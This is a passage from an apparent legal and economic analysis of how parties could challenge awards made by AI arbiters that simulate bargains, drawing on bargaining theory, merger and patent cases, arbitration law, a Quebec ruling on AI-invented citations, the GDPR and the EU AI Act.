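A party defending the award can reply that an error makes no difference, and whether this is true depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose B has no other work but the arbiter recorded 35 jobs for B instead of 40. Nash's award would be (60, 30) with either number, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give A about 76 hours instead of 72.

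Preventing an error takes less work than recomputing the award afterwards. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high relative to her income. The cause could be a clerical error, outdated records or the wrong formula. Showing Aisha her file before the decision would let her correct the error. A counterfactual explanation would expose it only if the explanation mentioned that ratio.

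A party can also object that the arbiter neglected evidence, even if every value it recorded is accurate. Suppose the arbiter correctly estimates from B's accounts that B's other work is worth 10 points, but A can show that B's only other customer has just closed. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That result is about averages, so A also has to show that the new fact is relevant to something the rule uses and roughly how much it matters.

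The strongest argument for upholding the arbiter's award would be that parties would have a reason to hold back evidence if they could use it later to reopen the award. This argument is fair if the arbiter asked for such evidence before deciding, but not if its forms had no place for it. A model may have no way of using an unexpected fact, so a person might have to revise the estimate. The model could then apply the same rule to the revised estimate.

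Some evidence wouldn't change the result even if the arbiter considered it. Nash's rule, for example, ignores whether a preference reflects a need or a taste, so a party with evidence of need has a complaint about the rule rather than about the arbiter's failure to consider that evidence.

Bargains also differ from loans in who gains from a correction. A bank wants to find applicants who will repay, so it benefits when a reliable one corrects its records. But the two firms' award is on the Pareto frontier, so any hours that A wins back come from B. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the parties' goals are aligned and leave adversarial cases to future work. An arbiter would have to let B answer A's evidence. B might then point out errors that had favoured A, and A could end up worse off than before the challenge.

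### Equally good models that give different awards

Suppose five models are equally accurate on past cases but value A's other work at 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. B has no other work. Nash's rule then gives A 60, 64, 68, 72 or 76 hours, and the arbiter happened to use the model that leads to 60.

The formula for loans doesn't apply directly, because an award is an amount and nearly every estimate will be slightly wrong. But the same reasoning gives a lower bound on the average error. The average distance between the five awards and the correct one is smallest if the correct one is the median, 68 hours. That average is 4.8 hours, so the five awards are off by at least 4.8 hours on average, whatever A's true no-deal outcome is. (For a yes-or-no decision, this calculation gives the size of the smaller group, as before.)

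To use this ground, A has to show that the models are equally good and that their awards differ enough to matter. The arbiter could say that it chose its model before it knew the parties and had to use some number. This is a good answer to an accusation of bias, but it doesn't make 60 more accurate than 76.

A can't claim 76 hours either, since that estimate is no better supported. Reporting the range and awarding the median would be a more suitable remedy. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the alternative models at random, without looking at the person's data. Otherwise, each firm could search for a model that favours it.

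This works only if the models differ on a question of fact. If one program applies the egalitarian rule and another applies Nash's, their awards of 40 and 60 hours are not estimates of the same quantity, so the calculation can't show which is closer to being right.

### Inputs on trial in *United States v. AT&T*

Courts have not yet judged an AI arbiter's simulated bargain on these grounds, but they have judged bargaining models made by human experts. The most detailed example concerns AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, part of a $108 billion transaction announced in 2016. Time Warner's Turner division licensed channels such as CNN to television distributors, and AT&T owned one of those distributors, DirecTV. The US government sued to stop the merger.

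The government's economist, Carl Shapiro, used Nash's theory. If Turner and a rival distributor fail to agree, the rival loses Turner's channels, which the industry calls a blackout. Turner loses fees and advertising revenue, but after the merger some of the rival's customers would switch to DirecTV, and the merged company would profit from them. A blackout would therefore cost it less, and this better no-deal outcome would let it demand higher fees.

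The size of this effect depends on how many customers the rival would lose, how many of those would switch to AT&T, and how much profit each would bring. Suppose a rival has a million customers and a fifth of those who leave go to AT&T. If 9% leave and each new customer is worth $1,324, AT&T gains about $23.8 million from the blackout. An equal split of the surplus raises Turner's fees by half of that, $11.9 million. If 5% leave and each new customer is worth $821, the increase is only $4.1 million. The million customers and the one-fifth share are invented, but the two sides fought over the figures for customer losses and profit per customer.

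Shapiro's full model predicted that rival distributors would pay $587 million more a year and that AT&T would save $352 million. The predicted net cost to consumers was $286 million in 2016, or about 27 cents per subscriber per month, and would rise later. The trial showed that this prediction changed easily.

| Change to the model | Predicted change in the monthly price per subscriber |
|---|---|
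| None | 27 cents higher |
| Average 2017 profit per new customer instead of the 2016 figure | About 13 cents higher |
| One large distributor's existing contract with Turner taken into account | About 5 cents higher |
| 20% of departing customers give up pay television instead of about 10% | 6 cents lower |

The estimate that 9% of customers would leave came mainly from consultants working for Charter, a competitor of AT&T. The consultants originally estimated 5% for existing customers and 6% for prospective ones. After a meeting with Charter, they raised these figures to 9% and 10% for Turner alone. Shapiro didn't know about the change when he first relied on the consultants' report, and he conceded that the original figures would largely eliminate the net increase in distributors' costs.

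In 2018 the trial judge, Richard Leon, refused to block the merger, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc., et al* (2019). According to the appeal court, Leon accepted Nash's theory in general but rejected its prediction for this merger. He gave more weight to AT&T's expert, who had studied earlier mergers of this type and found no statistically significant effect on prices.

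AT&T thus succeeded on what amount to the first two grounds. The subscriber figures were unreliable inputs, and the model neglected Turner's long-term contracts. The model also left out an irrevocable offer that Turner made to about 1,000 distributors a week after the government sued. For seven years, they could go to arbitration, in which each side would name a price and the arbitrator would pick one. The distributors could keep the channels until the arbitrator decided.

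That promise changed the no-deal outcome from a blackout to an arbitrator's decision. As the D.C. Circuit noted, Shapiro acknowledged that accounting for the promise would require "a completely different model". The example shows that a party can undermine a bargaining model by changing its own alternatives after the dispute begins. An AI arbiter would need a fixed date for measuring the no-deal outcome, or a reason for accepting later changes.

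#### The dispute over the economics

Leon doubted that Turner could raise its prices by threatening long blackouts, since none had ever happened and one would be disastrous for Turner. He relied on a comparison by Time Warner's chief executive, who had likened the merger's effect to being hit by a 950-pound weight instead of a 1,000-pound one. The comparison doesn't refute Nash's theory, in which the price depends on how much a blackout would cost rather than how likely one is. If a blackout costs Turner 950 instead of 1,000, Nash's rule raises its price by 25 even though no blackout takes place.

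Critics argued that Leon had made economic errors, which may also have affected how he read the evidence. Ordover, Sidak and Willig respond in *Professor Salop and U.S. v. AT&T* that the problems he found lay largely in the model's inputs, not in the model itself. The appeal court conceded that some of his statements, taken alone, could suggest he had answered the wrong question, but in context it took them to be about whether anyone would believe the threat.

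Bargaining theory partly supports this reading. In work by Binmore and his colleagues, an option that a party would never choose doesn't affect the price, so a permanent blackout might be the wrong disagreement point. But one would then have to ask what Turner loses during a short blackout, while talks continue, and whether the merger reduces that loss. Showing that a long blackout isn't credible doesn't answer either question. The criticism of the reasoning is therefore fair, although the government's prediction would probably have failed anyway because its inputs were weak.

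### A rule whose premises do not fit: *VirnetX v. Cisco*

VirnetX sued Apple for infringing its internet security patents, partly through FaceTime video calling. A jury awarded VirnetX $368,160,000 in damages, according to Chief Judge Prost's opinion for the appeal court in *Virnetx, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2014). An expert for VirnetX had estimated the royalty that the two companies would have agreed on, so this too was a simulated bargain.

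The expert offered three calculations. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Federal Circuit Addresses Key Damages Issues*, one took 1% of Apple's revenue from devices with the disputed features, and the other two used Nash's solution to divide Apple's extra profits from FaceTime. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reports that the expert started from an equal split and then moved to 45% for VirnetX and 55% for Apple, which gave $588 million in the first Nash calculation. The second used a customer survey to attribute 18% of sales to FaceTime, and the same split gave $606 million.

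The first of these Nash figures implies a total profit of about $1.3 billion. Moving from 50% to 45% therefore reduced the royalty by about $65 million, and both percentages needed justification.

The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, found the use of Nash's solution inadmissible and set aside the damages. The *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* (2014) quotes its main objection, that the expert had not established that the theorem's premises "actually apply to the facts of the case at hand". Akin Gump's *Federal Circuit Vacates Damages Award, Clarifies Smallest Salable Unit* compares the ruling with the court's earlier rejection of a rule of thumb that gave patent owners 25% of the profits. An equal split is just as arbitrary as 25% if nothing connects it to the two companies, though it may sound more scientific.

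Economists Incorporated's *Federal Circuit Again Scrutinizes Reasonable Royalties in Patent Damages* lists the premises of Nash's solution as well-defined preferences, perfect knowledge of the other side's preferences and alternatives, and equal bargaining skill. No real negotiation fully meets these conditions, so a court that insisted on all of them would never accept the solution. Law360's *A Guide To Understanding Fed. Circ.'s VirnetX Opinion* (2014) argues that the ruling doesn't logically go that far, though trial judges might react by demanding more from patent owners.

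A more sensible test is whether a false premise changes the result. Nash's rule splits all the profits equally only if neither company would have made any of them without a deal. If Apple could have earned 60% of the profits with a design that avoided the patents, only the other 40% would be surplus, and VirnetX's half would be about $261 million instead of $653 million.

A party challenging an AI arbiter should likewise name the premise it disputes, give the fact that contradicts that premise and show the effect on the award. The clearest example in the machine dispute is Nash's assumption that the parties can agree to a lottery. If the firms can't share the machine and the arbiter has no power to order a coin flip, the only efficient outcomes are (120, 0) and (0, 40). The product of the firms' gains is zero in both, so Nash's rule can't choose between them.

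An arbiter can defend some false premises by saying that it is aiming for a fair split rather than predicting what the firms would have agreed to. For example, it may be fair to treat the firms as equally skilled negotiators even if one negotiates poorly. That defense fails if the arbiter presents the award as the agreement they would have reached, and it doesn't excuse a no-deal outcome that nobody checked. The remedy is to recalculate from the facts of the case, or to use a different rule if Nash's doesn't apply. Moving an unsupported starting split by five points, as VirnetX's expert did, doesn't correct it.

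### Inconsistent rules and lack of notice

An arbiter might use a suitable rule and still treat a party unfairly by changing rules between disputes or during one. To show inconsistency, A needs to point to another dispute where the arbiter used a different rule even though the relevant facts were similar. The arbiter can usually point to some difference, such as a contract term or a custom in the trade.

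Such an answer succeeded in the AT&T appeal. The government complained that Leon had discounted testimony from rival distributors as self-interested but accepted testimony from Time Warner's executives, who were also self-interested. The D.C. Circuit accepted that inconsistent reasoning can be grounds for reversal. But it found that Leon had also discounted the rivals' testimony because it was largely speculation about the future, so the complaint failed.

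Proving that the arbiter was inconsistent doesn't settle the remedy. If it has used Nash's rule in half of its disputes and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in the rest, consistency alone doesn't determine which rule should apply to A. The best remedy is probably to recompute the award with the rule the arbiter had announced, or with its usual rule if it has one.

Lack of notice is easier to prove, because a party can show it from a single dispute. Suppose the arbiter announces Nash's rule. B has 60 jobs waiting but submits papers for only 40, because Nash's rule gives (60, 30) either way. After submissions close, the arbiter switches to Kalai-Smorodinsky and awards (72, 24). That rule would also have given (60, 30) if B had submitted papers for all 60 jobs. B loses six jobs because it didn't document the other 20, which were irrelevant under the announced rule.

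In *Johnson v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed a decision for a similar reason. It set aside the structure of the royalties that music streaming services had to pay for songs, because the Copyright Royalty Board had adopted it without giving the services adequate notice and so had denied them a fair chance to argue against it. The case is a closer parallel to an AI arbiter than VirnetX or AT&T because the Board was the decision maker, not an expert witness.

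The arbiter's natural defence is that earlier notice would have made no difference. B can answer by listing the evidence it would have submitted and recomputing the award with it. If B had only 40 jobs and no objection to raise, its complaint would be much weaker. When the complaint succeeds, the appropriate remedy is to announce the rule and reopen submissions. B can then argue against the rule but may still lose, because the lack of notice doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

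### An unfair baseline

In the jersey dispute, the buyer gets a full refund instead of half if the arbiter leaves the seller's hostile review out of the baseline. The buyer could accept every number and still object that the seller shouldn't profit from posting the review.

This is a challenge to the arbiter's standards, so the evidence Freiesleben and colleagues describe can't establish it. The buyer has to show that the baseline includes something that shouldn't count, and that removing it changes the award. The buyer's case is stronger if the arbiter has promised a fair outcome, because the buyer can then appeal to a standard the arbiter has accepted.

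An arbiter that has promised only a prediction can reply that the review is real and would have influenced the talks, and that it has no authority to decide whether the review was misconduct. That is a reason to refer the question to someone who has that authority, but not to assume in the meantime that the seller did nothing wrong. The arbiter could calculate one award that takes the review into account and one that doesn't, and let a court or a human arbitrator choose between them after ruling on the review.

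VirnetX and AT&T offer little guidance on this ground. The models in both cases were meant to estimate what companies would agree to, so the parties disputed the models' accuracy, not whether it was fair to count each side's bargaining power. A party who relies on this ground will need support from a contract or another area of law, such as the rules against benefiting from one's own wrongdoing.

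### From an expert's model to an arbiter's

Both courts in the expert cases refused to rely on a simulated bargain, but this offers limited encouragement to anyone who wants to contest one, because in each case a party had offered the model as evidence and had to persuade the court to accept it. AT&T only had to show that the government hadn't established its figure of 9% for lost subscribers, and didn't need to prove that 5% was right.

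An AI arbiter's model produces the decision itself, so a dissatisfied party is more like the government on appeal. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Leon's findings were clearly wrong, and held that a judge who chooses between two reasonable views of the evidence has not made a clear error. It upheld his decision despite what it called "problematic statements". If a reviewer gives an arbiter's estimates the same deference, A will need to do more than show that another estimate was equally reasonable. This would make it especially hard to contest an award on the ground that another model was equally good.

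The courts could also reject a bargaining model without having to replace it. Leon could let the merger go ahead, and the Federal Circuit could send the damages back for another decision. If A discredits the arbiter's model, someone still has to divide the 120 hours. A therefore needs to propose a better calculation or point to a default in the contract, such as an equal division, because a reviewer may otherwise prefer a doubtful award to none.

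The other major difference is how closely the parties can examine the figures. AT&T had its own economists, access to other companies' data and nearly six weeks of trial in which to question Shapiro's figures. Its lawyers could examine the documents and question the people who wrote them, which is how it learned that the consultants had changed their estimate. A small firm in a dispute over machine time will have none of this unless the arbiter discloses its inputs and where they came from.

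The courts' reasons for rejecting the models still apply to an arbiter. A theorem doesn't show that its premises hold in a particular case. A precise result is no more reliable than its least reliable input, and a model of a blackout is of little use if the parties would go to arbitration instead. An arbiter can meet these objections before it makes an award by recording the source of each estimate and testing how much the award changes when that estimate changes. If it claims to predict what the parties would agree to, it can also compare its predictions with agreements that similar parties reached.

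## What arbitration and data protection law allow a party to challenge

Suppose the two firms' contract makes the arbiter's decision a binding arbitration award. The arbiter awards (50, 35), and A can prove that B has no other work, so Nash's rule should have given (60, 30). A would probably still lose in court, because most arbitration law doesn't let a judge ask whether an award was right.

Asking that question is called merits review. Lawmakers bar it because people who choose arbitration have agreed to accept one decision from someone they picked. If the loser could have a court decide the dispute again, arbitration would add a stage to the lawsuit it was meant to replace. A therefore has to show a fault in the arbiter's powers or procedure. Individuals in the European Union may also have rights under data protection law.

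### The grounds for attacking an award

In the United States, section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) lets a court vacate (set aside) an award on four grounds. The law firm Fredrikson lists them as fraud or corruption in obtaining the award, evident partiality of the arbitrator, misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, and arbitrators having "exceeded their powers". Section 11 lets a court correct an award that contains an evident miscalculation, a mistaken description, a ruling on a matter the parties never submitted, or a defect of form.

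The parties can't add to these grounds. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and the toy company Mattel had agreed that a court could overturn their award for legal errors. The Supreme Court held that the grounds in the Act are exclusive. The two firms therefore can't have a federal court check whether the arbiter chose the right bargaining solution, even if both want it to. (Some states, including California, allow such clauses under their own arbitration law.)

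A court may uphold an award even when it contains a plain mistake. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes a 2025 dispute between a mortgage company and a loan officer, in which the appeal court upheld the award because the error wasn't critical, obvious or intentional enough. Some federal appeal courts also vacate awards for "manifest disregard" of the law, when an arbitrator identifies the governing law and then ignores it, but others don't. This doctrine would rarely help A, because no law requires a particular bargaining solution.

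Many other countries base their arbitration statutes on the Model Law of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). Article 34 of the Model Law lets a court set aside an award if:

- a party lacked capacity or the arbitration agreement was invalid
- a party had no proper notice or couldn't present its case
- the award went beyond what the parties submitted
- the tribunal or the procedure didn't match the parties' agreement
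- the law doesn't allow arbitration of the dispute, or the award conflicts with public policy.

A wrong result is not a ground for challenging an arbitral award. England is a partial exception because it allows appeals on points of English law, but parties can exclude these appeals and often do so by choosing an institution's rules.

These statutes assume a human arbitrator. Some countries require one, and the lawyers Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath give France and the United Arab Emirates as examples in Mealey's International Arbitration Report. In such a country, A might not need to challenge the bargaining solution if no human made the decision.

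### How a court would classify the complaint

The table shows how a court would probably treat some complaints about the machine award.

| A's complaint | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky would have been fairer than Nash | Error on the merits, no review |
| B has no other work, so the no-deal outcome is wrong | Error of fact, no review |
| The award applies Nash's rule from (0, 0) but gives (66, 27) | Miscalculation, open to correction |
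| The arbiter relied on figures from B that A never saw | Denial of the chance to be heard |
| B hid documents about its other work | Fraud |
| The contract names Nash's rule, but the arbiter used another | Excess of powers |
| The contract calls for a decision under the law, but the arbiter split a surplus | Excess of powers, but open to argument |

A party can see a miscalculation only if the award states the rule and the no-deal outcome. If the arbiter wrongly credits B with 10 points and then calculates correctly, the award contains a false input but no miscalculation. According to a briefing on Mondaq, several American Arbitration Association (AAA) rules let an arbitrator correct clerical or computational errors but not redetermine the merits. Article 33 of the Model Law also covers errors in computation, and normally gives the parties 30 days to ask the tribunal for a correction.

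The right to be heard gives a party wider grounds for challenge. Katten's *Fraud Proves To Be A Viable Ground* (2026) lists *Valve Corp. v. Graber* among the US cases in which awards failed in court that year. In July, a federal court in Washington state ruled that the arbitrator had wrongly based the award on evidence not shared with the parties. An AI arbiter risks the same objection if it takes B's no-deal utility from a confidential questionnaire or from something its language model learned in training. Keeping B's lowest acceptable offer secret therefore gives A a reason to challenge the award, unless at least A's lawyer could see the figure.

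It is less clear whether the arbiter must let the parties comment on the bargaining solution. Arbitrators don't normally circulate their reasoning in advance, and B would say the choice of solution is part of that reasoning. A could answer that it didn't expect a solution neither party had mentioned, and so had no chance to submit relevant evidence.

If B lied about its other work, A could allege fraud. According to Katten, a Florida federal court vacated an award of about $48 million in September 2026 because the winner had concealed documents and given false testimony about the date of a company purchase. The loser had to prove the fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and show that reasonable diligence wouldn't have uncovered it earlier and that it related to an important issue. The loser did not have to prove that an honest hearing would have ended differently.

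The diligence requirement matters for A. The losing party in the Florida case repeatedly asked for the missing documents during the arbitration but got them only later, through a separate lawsuit. A firm that never asked for B's accounts would be in a much weaker position.

### Splitting a surplus as a decision by fairness

A's best argument against the bargaining solution itself is that the arbiter had no power to use one. Article 28 of the Model Law requires a tribunal to decide according to rules of law unless the parties have expressly authorised it to decide by what it considers fair (*ex aequo et bono*, or as *amiable compositeur*).

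The lawsuit over 100 shows why a simulated bargain may break this rule. If the claimant has a 60% chance of winning and both sides have equal costs, the simulated settlement is 60. But a court would award either 100 or nothing, because the defendant either owes the money or doesn't. The arbiter has thus awarded a sum that the law would not award on any view of the facts. A can set out the argument as follows:

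1. A tribunal must decide by law unless the parties expressly authorised it to decide by fairness.
2. The law determines what each party is entitled to. It doesn't generally give a party half of what both would save by avoiding a trial.
3. An arbiter that splits this saving is therefore applying a standard of fairness, or predicting a settlement, rather than deciding by law.
4. The parties didn't expressly authorise either.
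5. The arbiter therefore exceeded its powers, or followed a procedure the parties hadn't agreed to.

American courts reach a similar result by asking whether the arbitrator was interpreting the contract. As Fredrikson explains, the Supreme Court held in *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* that arbitrators exceed their powers if they impose their own view of sound policy instead. An appeal court relied on this holding in a dispute over a $5 million prize for disproving claims about the 2020 election. The arbitrators had given the prize to a software developer, but the court vacated their award because they had added a requirement about the type of data that was not in the contest rules.

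B's main reply is that the parties gave the arbiter the authority when they agreed to the system. The strength of this reply depends on what they agreed to. If the contract names Nash's rule, the arbiter has express authority to use it and is applying the contract. If the contract names a particular system whose published documentation describes the rule, B can plausibly say that the documentation became part of the agreement. If the contract only sends disputes to "an AI system", express permission to split a surplus is hard to find.

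The arbitral institution's rules may also help B. The AAA's commercial rules let an arbitrator grant any remedy that is "just and equitable" and within the scope of the parties' agreement. But A could answer that this power covers only the choice of remedy and doesn't let the arbitrator ignore who was in the right. The AAA's international rules, like the Model Law, let an arbitrator decide by fairness only if the parties expressly authorise it. In Mealey's, the lawyers Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers expect that courts will eventually uphold clauses that explicitly leave standards such as "fair and reasonable" to AI-assisted decision-making.

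B can also argue that the arbiter used Nash's rule only to interpret the contract. White & Case's *Visionary Books Cafe LLC v. Bank OZK* reports that a bank's customer tried to overturn an award because the arbitrators had used a banking association's rules to interpret the account agreement, and that the challenge failed. If the firms' contract promises each a "fair share" of the machine, an arbiter could explain that it reads those words as the Nash solution. If A knew about the rule and took part without objecting, B can also argue that A waived the objection.

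The argument about powers is therefore strong when a contract requires the arbiter to apply a particular country's law and the award is a compromise that nobody authorised. It is weak in the shared machine case if the contract doesn't say who gets which hours, because there may be no legal entitlement for the arbiter to ignore. Awkwardly, an award is easier to challenge on this ground if the arbiter openly reports splitting a surplus than if it reaches the same figure and says it applied the law, because a court won't review whether it applied the law correctly.

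#### When the contract names the rule

An award is much easier to challenge when the contract specifies the rule the arbiter must follow. In *USAA Savings Bank v. Goff* (Judge Kirsch, 2026), an arbitrator had awarded a bank customer $10,000 in punitive damages. The contract required the arbitrator to review any such damages before they became final and to explain the result in writing. She declined because she thought the American Arbitration Association's rules didn't allow her to reconsider the merits. A US appeal court held that she had exceeded her powers because she had ignored a clear term rather than misread it.

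One judge dissented because he thought the arbitrator had at least arguably interpreted the clause, so judges can disagree about whether this ground applies even when the contract is clear.

If the firms' contract specifies Nash's rule with an idle machine as the no-deal outcome, an arbiter that credits B with 10 points of other work has disregarded an express term, and A has a good case. If the contract specifies Nash's rule but not the no-deal outcome, the 10 points are part of the arbiter's interpretation and probably beyond review. The firms can't give a federal court the power to review the merits, but they can limit the arbiter's powers by writing the contested choices into the contract.

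In *Goff*, the court sent the case back to the same arbitrator. Sending a case back to an AI arbiter would be useful only if the court identified what had to change, because the same program with the same inputs would probably give the same award.

### *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

The most important ruling so far on an arbitrator's use of AI is the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning. The case shows which kinds of complaint can succeed, although it didn't involve a simulated bargain.

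Osman, a care provider in Montreal, signed two agreements with a public health centre in August 2019. The first client didn't arrive for almost three years. Osman said beds had been available and claimed about C$1,225,000 for this period. The health centre refused in 2021. ARIHQ, the association representing Osman, sent a formal notice of disagreement in August 2024, although the governing agreement set a strict 90-day limit. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was late.

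To support the time limit's validity, Jeanniot cited an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the court decisions and earlier award didn't exist. The court decisions' reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The closest match to the earlier award was a real decision about a 30-day limit set by statute, but Jeanniot was citing authority for a limit set by contract. He cited no other authorities to support his own reasoning. According to a summary on Mondaq, neither party had relied on these sources.

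Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award violated public order because Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to agree on their own limitation periods. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court considers whether the result of an award is incompatible with public order, not whether the arbitrator interpreted the law correctly, so even an error about a mandatory rule is not a reason to annul. Quebec's Court of Appeal had also enforced contractual notice requirements, which differ from limitation periods.

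Their other argument, that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure, succeeded. Using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment in Quebec. But the parties had chosen an arbitrator from a list of ten and could expect that person to decide. Sheehan added that writing reasons is part of deciding, because a judge who tries to justify a first impression often discovers it was wrong. The arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret was another reason not to hand them to someone else.

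The health centre objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan answered that the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and inferred from the invented legal authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up checking the result.

Not every false citation will have this effect. The Superior Court of Quebec weighs three things:

- the nature of the breach, given the kind of arbitration involved
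- whether the breach undermines the integrity of the proceedings
- how far it affected the award.

Here the invented sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. It appears that nobody appealed.

In a comment posted under his name below Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a news report on the ruling, Jeanniot disputes the finding. He says that he wrote the whole award himself and that his reasoning was complete before he added references others had offered him. He admits that he had no formal process for checking them, and says his duty of discretion kept him from correcting the record in court.

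The comment isn't sworn evidence, but it shows the weak point in the judgment. Fake citations prove that nobody checked them, but they don't prove that a machine made the decision. If the comment is accurate, Sheehan was wrong about delegation but right that the arbitrator failed to check his sources. That failure could still support the annulment, though less strongly, because the false sources would have been added to the reasoning rather than forming its basis.

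#### What the ruling means for an AI arbiter

The ruling protects the parties' choice of decision-maker. Parties who chose an AI arbiter can hardly complain that an AI decided. But they could rely on the ruling if the operator secretly replaced the agreed system with a different model, or if the human reviewer they were promised signed the draft without reading it. The last complaint could arise with the AAA's AI Arbitrator, in which a human revises and signs the system's draft.

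Excessive reliance on AI will often be harder to prove than it was in the Quebec case. After that ruling, Simson (2026) asked in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone would detect it without glaring signs such as invented cases. Today's systems make such mistakes less often, and a simulated bargain need not cite any cases. A record of the reviewer's changes and the time spent on each file would be better evidence than the text of the award.

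Even a party that succeeds on this ground may end up with the same result. Osman won the right to a new arbitrator, who may also find that the notice was late and dismiss the claim again. If A gets the award annulled because the human reviewer never read the draft, a reviewer who does read it could still approve Nash's rule and the same 50 hours.

### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

An earlier American case raised the same issue but ended without resolving it. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games on Valve's platform Steam, claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct had made him overpay by $3,266.72. An AAA arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025.

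In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside. He argued that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and outsourced his role to AI. According to the first Mondaq briefing, he alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article and wanted to finish before a trip, and that the 29-page award appeared soon after the last written arguments. He also alleged that the award mentioned facts that were not in the record.

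These signs are much weaker than the invented authorities in Quebec. Arbitrators take trips and write quickly, and using ChatGPT for an article is little evidence of how someone decides a case. The claim about facts from outside the record is stronger, because a court can check it against the file and it would matter even if no AI was involved. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, reported that the petition itself attributed to an 1853 case a quotation that wasn't in it and that apparently came from other material on a legal AI company's website.

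In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without reaching the allegations. The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) governs how federal courts treat awards but doesn't by itself give them jurisdiction. LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law in the petition itself or more than $75,000 in dispute. His antitrust claims were federal, but a court considering a petition to vacate may not look through it to the original dispute for jurisdiction. The award was for zero dollars, and even tripled damages would have been only $9,800.16. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed the award by the time of the dismissal.

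A party with a small claim will therefore often have to go to a state court. In May 2026, however, the Supreme Court held in *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* that a federal court that pauses a lawsuit for arbitration keeps the power to confirm or vacate the award afterwards, as the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026) explains. This ruling would not have helped LaPaglia, who went straight to arbitration. NCLC's *Implications of the Latest Supreme Court Arbitration Case* stresses that the rules remain very different for cases not first filed in federal court.

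LaPaglia doesn't appear to have appealed, but others are raising the same complaint. *Fired Teacher Says AI Tainted Review And Arbitration* (Manganis, 2026) reported in September on a Massachusetts kindergarten teacher who accused her principal of using AI to write her final evaluation. She is suing for a new arbitration because, she says, the arbitrator then used AI to assess that accusation.

### Rights under the GDPR

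Arbitration law governs whether an award should stand. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against whoever controls the processing of their data, which could be the organisation running the arbiter.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are allowed only if necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Someone who has opted in to an AI arbiter has probably consented, but still has the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

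Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

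A good explanation for the buyer of the jersey would state that the arbiter multiplied both sides' gains, measured them from an outcome with no refund and both reviews left up, and gave the refund 57 of the buyer's 100 points. It could also state how many points would have led to a full refund. The ruling concerns the method the decision-maker actually used, so it probably doesn't entitle the buyer to know what the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given.

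The explanation may also reveal the seller's data or the operator's trade secrets. Under the ruling, the operator can't refuse to explain for this reason alone. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

These rights protect only human beings, so the two firms could not use them if both are companies. The buyer could, and so could a seller who trades as an individual. The rights also apply only to decisions made solely by automated means, which normally excludes an award that a human has properly reviewed. But in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders drew heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an award may still fall under article 22 even if a human arbitrator approves every draft.

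The GDPR also doesn't specify what a successful contest requires. A human reviewer who may only check the buyer's data for errors can't address a complaint that the seller's hostile review should have been left out of the no-deal outcome. The right to contest means little here unless the reviewer has the power to change both the no-deal outcome and the bargaining rule. It is unsettled how that power would fit with an arbitration law that makes the award final.

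### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. These include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts, as well as systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The Act's introductory text states that the dispute resolution category covers procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, and that humans must still make the final decisions.

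An operator might argue that a program that maximises a product of gains doesn't apply the law, so it isn't on the list. This argument would be risky because it concedes the central step in the claim that the arbiter decided by fairness without permission. In any case, a system that reads the parties' documents to estimate what they want is interpreting facts. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating a person's preferences, which an arbiter does when it models the buyer.

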